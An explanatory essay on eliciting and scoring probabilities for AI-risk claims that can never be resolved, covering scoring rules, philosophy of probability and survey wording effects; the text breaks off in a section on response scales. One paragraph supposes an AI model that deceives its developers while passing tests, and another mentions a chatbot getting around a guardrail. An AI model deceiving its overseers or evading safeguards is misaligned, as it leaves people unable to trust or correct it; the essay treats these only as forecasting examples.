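# Eliciting and scoring probabilities for AI risk claims that will never be resolved

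## Claims that will never be settled and how forecasts are normally scored

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence often state them as probabilities, and some of those probabilities concern events that nobody will be able to check. For example, *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024) is a question about what would effectively be human extinction. It was posted on Metaculus, a website where members of the public forecast events. Seventy-six forecasters answered, and their combined forecast was 2%. Forecasting closes on January 1, 2100, and Metaculus has scheduled the answer for July of that year.

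It is hard to think of anything that could show whether this 2% is a good forecast. If the event happens, the few survivors are unlikely to check forecasts on a website. If it does not happen, forecasters at 0.01%, 2% and 30% will all have seen the outcome they thought more likely than not. Estimates also differ widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) cites a survey that asked 1,321 AI researchers about extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic put the chance of extinction within the next decade at more than 10%, according to *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026).

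Each of these numbers is a credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. None of them has a usable resolution, the point at which an observed outcome settles a forecasting question.

### Why some claims never resolve

There are five reasons why a claim about AI risk may never be resolved, and a scoring method that works in one case may not work in another.

The Metaculus question is a terminal claim. If the event happens, all payments end, so a forecaster who wants to be paid has reason to answer zero whatever she believes.

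Distant claims concern outcomes that would leave plenty of witnesses but come too late to be useful for scoring forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments and expert panels, asks about catastrophes in which AI kills at least a tenth of the world's population. In its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), four leading AI models gave such a catastrophe by 2100 a median probability of 12.3%, while a panel of human experts gave 5%. Up to nine in ten people could survive, and someone could in principle reward whoever came closest. But a forecaster who is 40 in 2026 would be 114 in 2100. The wait may also make the forecasts worse. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) cites earlier work suggesting that people make bolder, more theory-driven forecasts when feedback on their accuracy is slow.

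Counterfactual claims are about what would have happened if events had gone differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports two conditional forecasts from a survey of May and June 2026. The median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, so that AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, and at 10% if progress is rapid, so that AI can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. At most one of these scenarios will happen, and nobody will observe what would have followed from the other, so no observation can confirm that rapid progress multiplies the risk by five. Claims about policy have the same problem. If governments ban some kind of AI and no catastrophe follows, nobody can observe whether one would have happened without the ban.

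Other claims are disputed because people do not agree on what the words cover. One example is "Humanity will lose control of AI by 2050." Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature in *The Loss of Control Playbook* and found no consensus on what loss of control is. Even the two definitions from the broadest consultations differ. The definition in the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large group of experts, requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. The definition in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and that loss could be temporary.

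The sentence about 2050 has an even wider range of possible readings. According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a chatbot that gets around one of its guardrails is technically a loss-of-control event. Stix and colleagues distinguish three degrees of loss of control, the most severe of which is human extinction. The sentence is therefore already true on the first reading and a terminal claim on the most severe one. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin (2026) attributes the confusion to the fact that even authors who discuss the subject at length don't establish what control is before describing its loss.

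Forecasting organizations guard against this by writing resolution criteria in advance. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On June 12, 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute ruled that the suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models. The criterion is open to dispute, but the institute could use it to decide the case. Loss of control has no comparable criterion that is widely accepted.

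Finally, hidden claims concern a fact that already exists but that nobody can see. Kauk asked 241 language models to name the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe, and 88% of their answers were "rogue AI", a category that includes systems that appear to be under control but are not. Suppose someone gives a 15% probability that a particular model now in use is deceiving its developers in this way. The claim is already true or false, but a controllable model and a competent deceiver would both behave well in tests, so the developers might one day catch the deception but could hardly prove its absence. If they score forecasts only when they catch deception, every forecaster should answer 100%, the opposite of the distortion that extinction produces.

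These five reasons only partly overlap with a classification from economics. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) reviews more than 25 schemes for rewarding honest answers that the person asking cannot check. It divides the problem into four classes by who can observe the fact and when.

| Who observes the fact | Lehmann's examples | A comparable AI claim |
|---|---|---|
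| Only the respondent, as far as the asker can ever tell | Side effects in a drug trial; the effect of a policy; long-term forecasts | A catastrophe by 2100; the risk on the path not taken |
| The asker too, after a short wait | Demand for a product next quarter | A government restricting an AI release by 2030 |
| The respondent, but only in the past | An eyewitness account of a crime | What staff saw in an unrecorded accident at an AI laboratory |
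| The asker, but in a situation where rewards have become meaningless | A firm's bankruptcy; a global catastrophe | AI extinction before 2100 |

Terminal claims have their own class in both schemes. Lehmann groups distant and counterfactual claims together, which makes sense for an asker who needs an answer now. For scoring, they are worth separating, because an institution that outlives the forecaster could settle a distant claim but not a counterfactual one. Hidden claims fit his scheme awkwardly, because a drug-trial patient knows her own side effects, while an outside expert who guesses at a model's aims has only indirect evidence. Disputed claims do not fit at all, since each of the four classes requires a definite fact for someone to observe.

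### Scoring when the outcome arrives

Most forecasting research has studied questions that resolve quickly. Karger and colleagues note that such questions tend to be of debatable relevance to existential risk, while the clearly relevant ones resolve after decades or never. Still, the methods for quick questions are the standard that any substitute has to approach.

The most common measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question. (Some authors add the squared gaps for "yes" and "no", which doubles all the scores.) The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is never above zero, and higher is better.

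Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting her true credence. For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. Let p be her credence and q the probability she reports. By her own lights the event happens with probability p, which costs her (1 − q)², and fails to happen with probability 1 − p, which costs her q². Her expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

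= p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Nothing she reports can change p(1 − p), and (q − p)² reaches its minimum of zero only when q = p.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that some government will block the release of an AI model within a year. The table shows her Brier score for several probabilities she might report, and the scores she should expect given her belief. The log scores use natural logarithms.

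| Report | Brier if it happens | Brier if it does not | Expected Brier | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.200 | minus infinity |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.170 | −0.545 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.160 | −0.500 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.170 | −0.526 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.250 | −0.693 |

A forecaster who reports a probability ten points above or below what she believes worsens her expected Brier score by 0.01. The Brier and log scores differ most at the extremes. If she answers 0% and the event happens, her penalty is 1 under the Brier score and infinite under the log score.

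Not every reasonable-looking rule has this property. If the organizers charged her the gap between forecast and outcome without squaring it, her expected charge would be 0.2(1 − q) + 0.8q, or 0.2 + 0.6q, and she would do best to report zero. Even under a proper rule, as Lehmann notes, someone who dislikes risk may hedge, because the guarantee holds for people who care only about their expected reward.

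Under a proper rule, forecasters get their best score on average by reporting what they believe, but one resolved question is weak evidence of who forecasts well. If no government blocks a release, the honest forecaster who said 20% scores 0.04, while a rival who carelessly said 0% gets a perfect score of 0. Researchers therefore check calibration across many questions. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 20% of the claims to which she gives 20% turn out to be true, and likewise for every other probability she uses.

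That check needs a lot of data. With ten unrelated questions at 20%, a perfectly calibrated forecaster has about an 11% chance of seeing none of the events happen, and the typical error in the observed share is 13 percentage points. With 225 questions, the error falls to just under 3 points. Calibration is also only one part of accuracy. If 20 of 100 events occur, a forecaster who says 20% every time is calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.16. Another forecaster might identify 25 likelier events, 15 of which occur, and give those 60% and the rest about 7%. She is just as well calibrated, but her Brier score is 0.107, which is better because lower scores are more accurate.

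Superforecasters are people who have repeatedly shown this kind of accuracy. The term comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting tournaments. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, which summarizes a 2022 tournament, describes superforecasters as having a history of accuracy "over short time horizons". Tetlock and his co-authors do not assume that the skill extends to 2100. Karger and colleagues expect the most useful participants in existential-risk tournaments to be people who revise their short-range beliefs well, and they base their case for these tournaments on gains that may reach only one to five years ahead.

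Ranking forecasters takes a large sample, even on short-run questions. ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, lists a system on its preliminary leaderboard only after at least 225 of its forecasts on one type of question have resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the leading system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters in July 2026. If the two were equally accurate, a gap as large as the measured one would occur by chance about 40% of the time. A question about extinction by 2100 has only one outcome, so it cannot provide a large enough sample to rank forecasters.

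### Private information, common priors and equilibrium

Without an outcome, an organizer can still compare a forecast with other people's forecasts. When a proper scoring rule uses a real outcome, a forecaster expects to do best by reporting her true belief, whatever others report. Once her reward depends on their reports, her best report can depend on them too, so the problem becomes one of game theory.

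Private information, which theorists call a signal, is evidence that only one forecaster has. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an untranslated article in an uncommon language. A forecaster who has read it may have good reason to change her mind, but if her pay depends on matching people who have not read it, she also has a reason not to report the change. In AI, the private information might be an unpublished test result, and an outsider would especially want the opinion of someone who had seen it.

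Many of the schemes also assume a common prior, meaning that all forecasters would agree if they had the same evidence. Suppose everyone starts at 5% for some claim about AI, and then one person sees a result that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Her odds go from 1:19 to 4:19, which is about 17%, and under a common prior anyone else who saw the result would reach the same probability. Someone who started at 1% would reach only 4%. Lehmann reports that respondents in published forecasting data often have very different priors. The spread of 0% to 70% among AI researchers suggests the same for AI risk, although we can't tell from the answers alone how much of the spread comes from different evidence.

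Karger and colleagues define an equilibrium as a set of forecasts in which nobody could earn more by changing only their own. In a truthful equilibrium, each person does best by being honest if the others are honest. In an uninformative equilibrium, everyone gives the same answer whatever their evidence. The problem is that one payment rule can allow both. Lehmann imagines a journal that pays its reviewers according to how well their verdicts agree. If they all reject every paper, they earn at least as much as they would by reading the papers and reporting honestly.

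A panel paid to agree about extinction could settle in the same way on 0%, or on a familiar published figure. Answers can also cluster without payment for agreement. The median risk estimate from the 241 language models in Kauk's study was 10%, and the spread of their estimates was one-fifth as wide as that of the AI researchers. Of the models' explanations, 18% referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk thinks the shared figure is unlikely to be an independent judgment.

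## What a probability means when no outcome will test it

An insurer who gives a driver a 2% chance of an accident this year means, roughly, that 2 in 100 similar drivers will have one. A 2% chance of extinction can't mean the same thing, because there is no set of similar planets in which to count extinctions. The number has to express the forecaster's own uncertainty. The standard account of how a number can express uncertainty relies on bets that someone can settle.

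### The betting account

The philosopher Frank Ramsey and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed this account independently in the 1920s and 1930s. In de Finetti's version, a forecaster sets the price of a ticket that pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. Another person then chooses to buy the ticket from her or sell it to her at that price. Suppose she thinks the event has a 20% chance. If she sets the price at 30 cents, he can sell her a ticket that she thinks is worth only 20 cents. If she sets it at 10 cents, he can buy the ticket from her for half of what she thinks it is worth. She expects no loss from either choice only if she sets the price at 20 cents, and that price is her credence.

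De Finetti's betting rules require the forecaster to price every ticket and accept every trade, at stakes so small that she values each dollar equally (Flaminio, Godo and Hosni, 2014, *On the logical structure of de Finetti's notion of event*). Both parties must also agree in advance on the circumstances that would settle the ticket. Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, argues that almost all commentators have overlooked how important this condition was to de Finetti. On Berkovitz's reading, de Finetti regarded probabilities as instruments for managing uncertainty, and an expectation about something nobody can verify is useless as an instrument.

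If a bet will never be settled, the price a person would pay for it no longer measures her belief. Flaminio and colleagues consider the claim that a particular number of raindrops fell on Russell Square in London last winter. Nobody will ever find out whether it is true, so a buyer who pays up front is certain to lose money at any price above zero, and the price has to be zero. The same holds for the claim that some other number fell. Exactly one of the two claims is true, so a person's credences in them should add up to 1, but the prices add up to 0.

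If the buyer pays only at settlement, she never pays, so she risks nothing whether the price is 1 cent or 99. Berkovitz extends this point to the Brier score, which de Finetti came to prefer to bets because a forecaster who faces a bookmaker may have strategic reasons to misstate her credence. Berkovitz multiplies each squared gap between forecast and outcome by 1 if people can verify the event and by 0 if they cannot. A forecaster's penalty for an unverifiable claim is then zero whatever she reports.

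People could verify only one of the two answers to whether humanity will go extinct before 2100. Flaminio and colleagues leave the probability undefined for a similar kind of claim, such as that a certain computer program will eventually stop. If the program stops, someone can see that it has, but if it runs forever, people may never be sure that it will. With extinction, people could confirm only the "no", so a ticket that pays out on extinction is worthless to its buyer, however likely she thinks extinction is.

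De Finetti might still have allowed a probability here. He thought verifiability was often vague, and Berkovitz says he accepted highly idealized kinds of verification. An imaginary observer who outlived humanity could determine whether the bet had won, although no one would be left to receive the payout.

### Credence as a disposition to choose

Ramsey (1926), in *Truth and Probability*, called betting a "fundamentally sound" but inexact way to measure belief. An extra dollar is worth less to someone who already has many, some people enjoy gambling and others hate it, and the offer of a bet may change a person's opinion. He preferred to define the strength of a belief as the extent to which someone is prepared to act on it, even if the action never takes place. He compared this to calling arsenic poisonous even if nobody eats it, because it would kill anyone who did.

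One of his examples involves no bet. A traveler at a crossroads takes the road he thinks is right, then sees someone across the fields whom he could ask. Walking over to ask is worthwhile if the effort is less than the difference in value between the right and wrong destinations, multiplied by the probability that he is on the wrong road. If the destinations differ by 100 units and he would accept at most 25 units of effort to ask, his credence that he is on the right road is 1 − 25/100, or 75%. An observer who knew those values could work this out from the farthest he would walk, without knowing where the road goes.

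Ramsey's general definition replaces prizes with whole worlds, so nobody has to collect winnings afterwards. He first puts numbers on how much a person values different worlds, using something like a coin toss whose result she does not care about. He then looks for a world that she values exactly as much as a gamble. Suppose she values a good future at 100 and extinction at 0, and is indifferent between getting a world worth 98 for certain and taking a gamble that gives her extinction if the AI claim is true and the good future if it is false. Her credence in the claim is then (98 − 100)/(0 − 100), or 2%.

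This comes close to solving the problem, but it relies on an assumption that is hard to grant for extinction. Ramsey supposes in a footnote that, for any value on the scale, there is a world of that value in which the claim is true. For most people, no world in which everyone dies is as good as a prosperous one. His method should give the same credence whichever worlds the questioner uses, but the extinction worlds available for checking this are all near the bottom of the scale.

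Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) faces a related difficulty. It derives both probabilities and values from a person's preferences among acts, and its proof requires acts that have the same consequence in every possible state of the world. If a comfortable retirement is one of the consequences, some act must provide it even in the state where everyone is dead. Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) avoids this by having people rank claims instead of acts, including "Humanity goes extinct", according to how much they would welcome the news that each was true.

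In Jeffrey's theory, however, preferences alone may not determine the probabilities. Suppose one person gives extinction a 2% chance and considers it 10 units worse than her overall prospects, while another gives it a 1% chance and considers it 20 units worse. For both, extinction contributes −0.2 to expected value. If there is a limit to how bad things can get, their other probabilities and values can differ so that they make the same choice in every situation. We therefore can't tell from how much people would sacrifice to prevent extinction whether they think it likely or just very bad.

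A lottery with known odds can separate a person's credence from how bad she thinks the outcome is. Usually, the questioner offers her a choice between a prize if the event happens and the same prize if she draws a red ball from an urn, then changes the number of red balls until she has no preference. A prize is useless after extinction, but the questioner can make extinction the outcome of both options. Suppose a machine would remove all extinction risk from AI and instead kill everyone with a known probability, leaving the future otherwise unchanged. If she would accept the swap at 1% and refuse it at 3%, her credence is between those figures, however bad she thinks extinction is.

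Nobody can reward her for answering carefully, since the machine does not exist. She could also say whether she thinks extinction is more or less likely than drawing the red ball. Berkovitz notes that de Finetti himself began a 1937 account of probability with comparisons of this kind, which do not involve money. But Berkovitz also warns that people may have no opinion about an event until someone asks, so the question may create the credence it is supposed to measure.

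### Closeness to the truth

In 1998, the philosopher James Joyce offered an account that does not depend on choices. He treats a person's credences as her best estimates of truth values, which are 1 for true claims and 0 for false ones. If humanity survives to 2100, a 2% credence in extinction by then was off by 0.02 and a 30% credence was off by 0.30. If humanity dies out before then, the 30% credence was closer. These distances exist even if nobody is there to measure them, so extinction poses no special difficulty for this account.

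Joyce used this idea to argue that credences should obey the laws of probability. Suppose someone gives extinction 2% and survival 90%, which add up to only 92%. She could raise them to 6% and 94%. Adding the squared gaps for the two claims gives the following totals.

| Credences in extinction and survival | Total if humanity survives | Total if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 2% and 90% | 0.0104 | 1.7704 |
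| 6% and 94% | 0.0072 | 1.7672 |

The second pair is more accurate in both cases, so she can tell without waiting for an outcome that her original credences were worse than they needed to be. But the argument does not help her choose between the pairs (2%, 98%) and (30%, 70%), because each is more accurate than the other in one of the two cases.

Berkovitz rejects Joyce's argument and criticizes the Brier score as a measure of how useful a credence is. His criticism applies to a single claim about extinction. Any credence strictly between 0 and 1 is compatible with either outcome, and if only closeness to the outcome mattered, the ideal credence would always be 0 or 1. Joyce's account explains what it means for 2% to have been nearer the truth than 30%, but that doesn't settle whether 2% was the better judgment given the evidence.

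### Claims that may have no truth value

The median expert gave a 10% probability of a catastrophe if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid. If progress turns out to be slow, it is hard to say what that 10% was a probability of.

On de Finetti's account, "catastrophe if progress is rapid" is true if progress is rapid and there is a catastrophe, false if progress is rapid and there is no catastrophe, and neither true nor false if progress is slow. According to Baratgin's *Discovering Early de Finetti's Writings on Trivalent Theory of Conditionals*, scholars usually date this three-valued theory to 1935. A bet on the claim is called off if progress is slow. Ramsey likewise explained a person's belief in one thing given another as the odds she would accept now on a bet that is valid only if the condition holds. He distinguished this from what she would believe on learning that the condition was true,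 since the news might change her thinking in other ways.

So the 10% can have a clear meaning in 2026. Someone deciding whether to speed up AI research can use it as a guide and compare it with a lottery that will be held only if progress is rapid. After 2030 the claim becomes "if progress had been rapid, there would have been a catastrophe", which may resemble a claim about how an untossed coin would have landed. If the answer would have depended on chance events that never happened, there may be no fact of the matter. People can still say whether the claim seems more likely than drawing a red ball, but on Joyce's account their credence then has no truth value to be close to.

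One could instead measure how far a credence is from an objective chance. The untossed coin had a 50% chance of heads, and perhaps the catastrophe had some definite chance in a world with rapid progress. A credence of 10% would then be an estimate of that chance. De Finetti could not have accepted this, because he denied that objective probabilities exist.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

In the machine example, a person might gladly swap AI risk for a 0.05% chance of extinction and refuse to swap it for a 15% chance, but have no settled preference between 0.1% and 10%. Reducing the machine's risk from 2% to 1.9% would not help her decide. Supporters of imprecise probabilities think her credence is then the whole range, and that choosing 2% would suggest she has evidence that she doesn't. In de Finetti's terms, she would pay at most a tenth of a cent for the ticket on extinction and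 sell it for no less than 10 cents. His rules forbid this because they require a single price for buying and selling.

The range affects some decisions more than others. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 200 units and a safety measure would halve its probability. The table shows the measure's expected gain, minus its cost, at each end of the range.

| Cost of the measure | Net gain if the risk is 0.1% | Net gain if the risk is 10% |
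|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | +0.05 | +9.95 |
| 1 | −0.90 | +9.00 |
| 12 | −11.90 | −2.00 |

She should adopt the cheapest measure and reject the most expensive one wherever the risk lies in the range. The measure that costs 1 unit is worthwhile only if the risk is above 1%, so she can't decide on it from the range alone and needs a further rule. She might choose the option with the smallest worst-case expected loss. At a 10% risk, her expected loss is 20 units without the measure and 11 with it, so she adopts it. She would make the same choice if she believed the risk was 10%. A rule that puts the burden of proof on people who want the measure could lead to the same choice as believing the risk was 0.1%.

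Replacing the range with one number does not avoid the problem, because the number depends on how she averages. The ordinary midpoint of 0.1% and 10% is about 5%, while the geometric midpoint is 1%. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates calculates a best estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but he prefers to show the whole distribution because he thinks averages are misleading when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. A distribution is more definite than a range, because it also specifies which parts of the range are more likely. For a single decision like the one above, only the distribution's mean affects the expected gain.

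Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster's uncertainty about her own probability affects scoring. A proper scoring rule assumes that she has one true credence. If she has a wide distribution instead, the rule rewards her for reporting its mean, although its median may be closer to what people have in mind when they ask what she believes. For example, if she spreads her belief evenly on a log scale from 0.1% to 10%, the median is 1% and the mean is about 2.1%.

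### Whether such numbers should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue that nobody can justify an estimate of extinction risk from AI well enough to give people the explanation a government owes them when it restricts what they may do. Forecasters usually justify a probability by pointing to similar cases. Car insurers can choose among different sets of past drivers, but their estimates might vary by only about 20% as a result. People have compared extinction from AI with animal extinctions, industrial accidents and the industrial revolution, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these is informative about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

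A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Scientists have never observed an asteroid impact that could wipe out humanity, but they can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts and calculate how much energy a catastrophic one would need. Forecasters have no comparable model of technological progress and government, so they rely on judgment, and their estimates of AI risk differ by factors of 100 or more.

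Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a good track record can help identify which forecasters to trust about extinction. This is partly because skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to something so different, and partly because ordinary scores hardly penalize people who overestimate rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports less than 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each forecaster would need to make on the order of 100 million forecasts for the better one to have a 95% chance of getting the better log score. With the Brier score, each would need to make about a trillion.

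Those numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck affects their scores far more than the small difference in skill does. If both answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, about a thousand would be enough. A long record on rare events could therefore reveal this fault, contrary to their claim that it is undetectable. Their doubt about whether the skill carries over to forecasting AI extinction does not depend on the calculation.

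The usual reply is that governments cannot avoid probabilities by declining to state them. If a government weighs costs against expected benefits and rejects the measure that costs 1 unit, it is acting as though the risk is below 1%. De Finetti made the related observation in 1933 that someone drawing up a budget relies on the conditions that seem likely in the circumstances, even if they are unusual, and does not need a precise rule for judging them.

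A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay used this reply to challenge their policy advice. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development, which they think are likely to increase existential risk, and to adopt policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. The reader asked how they could be so confident about the effect of restrictions if forecasts are so unreliable, and whether policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high.

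The reply is correct for a government that decides by expected costs and benefits, but it gives only a threshold, which depends on the other numbers. A government might reject the measure because it doubts that the measure would halve the risk, or because it puts the loss at less than 200 units. It might also think that a disputed forecast is not a legitimate basis for restricting people, in which case its refusal implies no probability. Even when a decision does imply that the government puts the risk below 1%, that is not evidence that the risk is below 1%.

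Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can in principle assign probabilities to unique events, and they describe their objection as empirical. They make a strong case that the published estimates lack the support a government would need to defend a burdensome restriction. This does not show that the risk is small. The weakness of the estimates also matters much less for policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were only 0.1%, because governments could adopt them without deciding whether the risk is 0.1% or 10%.

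## Asking for very small and loosely defined probabilities

Part of the gap between 0.1% and 10% may come from people answering different questions. One forecaster may be thinking of extinction by 2100 and another of a permanent loss of human control at any date, so they could give those two answers without disagreeing. To get a number that other people can use, an organizer has to define the event, fix a date, choose a response scale, collect the answers and combine them. Suppose the organizer starts with the draft question "Will AI cause an existential catastrophe?"

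### Defining the event

Philosophers usually take "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. That includes permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but never again decide their own future. The term is also used more loosely. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, says the organizers of the institute's 2022 tournament split existential catastrophe into two types. They defined a "catastrophe" as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years, or about 800 million people today, and "extinction" as fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

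The table shows how some imagined outcomes would count under the two thresholds and under the philosophers' definition.

| What AI causes | Tournament catastrophe | Tournament extinction | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills 15% of people in two years, and society recovers | Yes | No | No |
| Wars kill 1.5% of people a year for ten years, and society recovers | No | No | No |
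| AI systems take permanent control without killing anyone | No | No | Yes |
| All but 10,000 people die within a year, and the survivors never rebuild | Yes | No | Yes |
| All but 4,000 people die within a year, and their descendants rebuild | Yes | Yes | No |

An argument that matters under one definition may be irrelevant under another. Some people thought extinction unlikely because millions of humans live in very remote places and an AI would have little reason to make the effort to kill them. This supports a low probability of extinction, but it has no bearing on whether AI could take permanent control. The definition also affects how much people seem to disagree. The tournament's experts put the risk of extinction from all causes six times as high as the superforecasters did, but their figure for catastrophe was only about twice as high.

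Somebody could check a death count if enough people survived to do it, but nobody can ever confirm that disempowerment is permanent, because humans might regain control later. Adding disempowerment to the question covers more of what people fear but makes the claim harder to resolve.

She must also decide what counts as "caused by AI". Karger mentions the worry that investment in AI might increase the risk from biological weapons. If terrorists use a language model to design a virus, the deaths could count as an AI catastrophe, a biological one or both. If they count as both, she can't add the separate risks to get a total.

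Well-known people's estimates often include none of these details. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from below 0.01% for the computer scientist Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, and warns that "doom" may mean extinction, existential catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. It gives 10–25% for Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes his prediction as "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". The pandemic in the first row of the table would arguably fit that description, so his figure can't be compared with an estimate of extinction risk.

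### Fixing the date

The organizer decides to ask about extinction, and her second draft is "Will AI cause the number of living humans to fall below 5,000?" The question still needs a date, because without one, a forecaster who expects humanity to last a million years has to consider the risk over that whole period.

Karger describes a later project with 22 participants, some worried about AI and others sceptical. The worried group put the risk by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%, a 250-fold difference. The organizers also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, including cases where AI halves the human population and greatly reduces human wellbeing. The worried group put that risk at 40% and the sceptics put it at 30%.

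The date and the definition both changed, so we can't tell exactly how much each contributed. A millennium contains about 13 periods of 77 years. If the sceptics thought each period carried the same 0.1% risk, they would give 1.3% for the whole millennium. To reach 30%, they must expect the danger to grow after 2100 or think the added outcomes are much more likely than the original ones. For the worried group, a constant risk of 25% per period would give a total of 98%. Their answer of 40% implies that they expect much of the danger to come before 2100 and the survivors to be fairly safe afterward. An organizer who asked only about 2100 would have missed how much the two groups agree about the long run.

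An organizer can ask when an event will happen by naming a year and asking for the probability that it happens by then, or by naming a probability and asking for the year. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance by 2050 should answer "10%" to the first question and "2050" to the second. In 2016 the research group AI Impacts used both forms to ask AI researchers when AI would reach various milestones. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the form of the question affected the answers to every prediction question in the survey. The paper averages the two forms because there was no way to tell which was better.

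Even a consistent respondent gives only a few points on a curve. In AI Impacts' surveys, each person gave three pairs of years and probabilities per milestone. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that analysts must fit a continuous distribution to each person's answers before combining them, and that both steps involve judgment. An organizer who wants a probability for 2100 should ask for it directly, because otherwise the figure will depend partly on which curve she picks.

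### How wording changed researchers' answers

AI Impacts has also asked researchers about extinction in several ways. According to its *FAQ*, it ran its survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, but the 2024 results were still "coming soon" in October 2025. The figures below come from the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which had 2,778 respondents.

The median of 5% that Kauk cites comes from this survey's question about "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 16.2% for the same answers. *Expert Opinion* notes that the means across the survey's similar questions ranged from 9% to 19.4%.

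| What researchers estimated | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction, if AI can outperform humans at all tasks | 9% | 5% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 16.2% | 5% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 14.4% | 5% |
| The same, at any date, because humans cannot control advanced AI | 19.4% | 10% |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction, so the answers in the last row should be no higher than those in the second. Yet they were higher on both measures. Different researchers answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, and part of the difference may be chance. But people often judge an event more likely when the question describes a way it could happen, as the phrase "human inability to control" AI does.

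The first row is odd in the opposite direction. It has the lowest mean, even though its question assumes that AI can already outperform humans at everything, which ought to raise the risk, and "extremely bad" could cover more than extinction and disempowerment. The response format may explain this. Respondents to that question divided 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. Someone with no idea might start from an even split, which is 20% for each of five outcomes but 50% for a yes-or-no question. Psychologists call this effect partition dependence.

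The choice of question matters when people quote the survey. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance to consequences as serious as extinction. The lower figure comes from the five-outcome question. A campaigner could therefore cite the same survey to say that either a large minority or a slight majority of researchers see a risk of 10% or more.

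Comparing surveys is even riskier. The organizers of a public event at Harvard University adapted the 5% question for their audience and got a mean of 50.5% before the event began. They had added a parenthesis about "unimpeded" AI development and replaced free numerical answers with ranges. The audience had also chosen to attend an event about AI risk, and they answered more than two years after the researchers did. The paper on the event lists all of these differences as possible reasons for the gap, but the data can't separate their effects.

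### Choosing the response scale

The organizer's third draft includes a date: "Will AI cause the number of living humans to fall below 5,000 before the end of 2100?" Forecasters could not mark the difference between 0.01% and 0.1% on a line from 0% to 100%, the obvious way to collect answers. If the line is 10 centimetres long, 1% is a millimetre from the end and 0.01% is a hundredth of a millimetre from it. Having forecasters choose from a list of ranges can be worse. If the lowest range is 0–20% and the organizer records its midpoint, a forecaster whose answer is 0.01% is counted as 10%.

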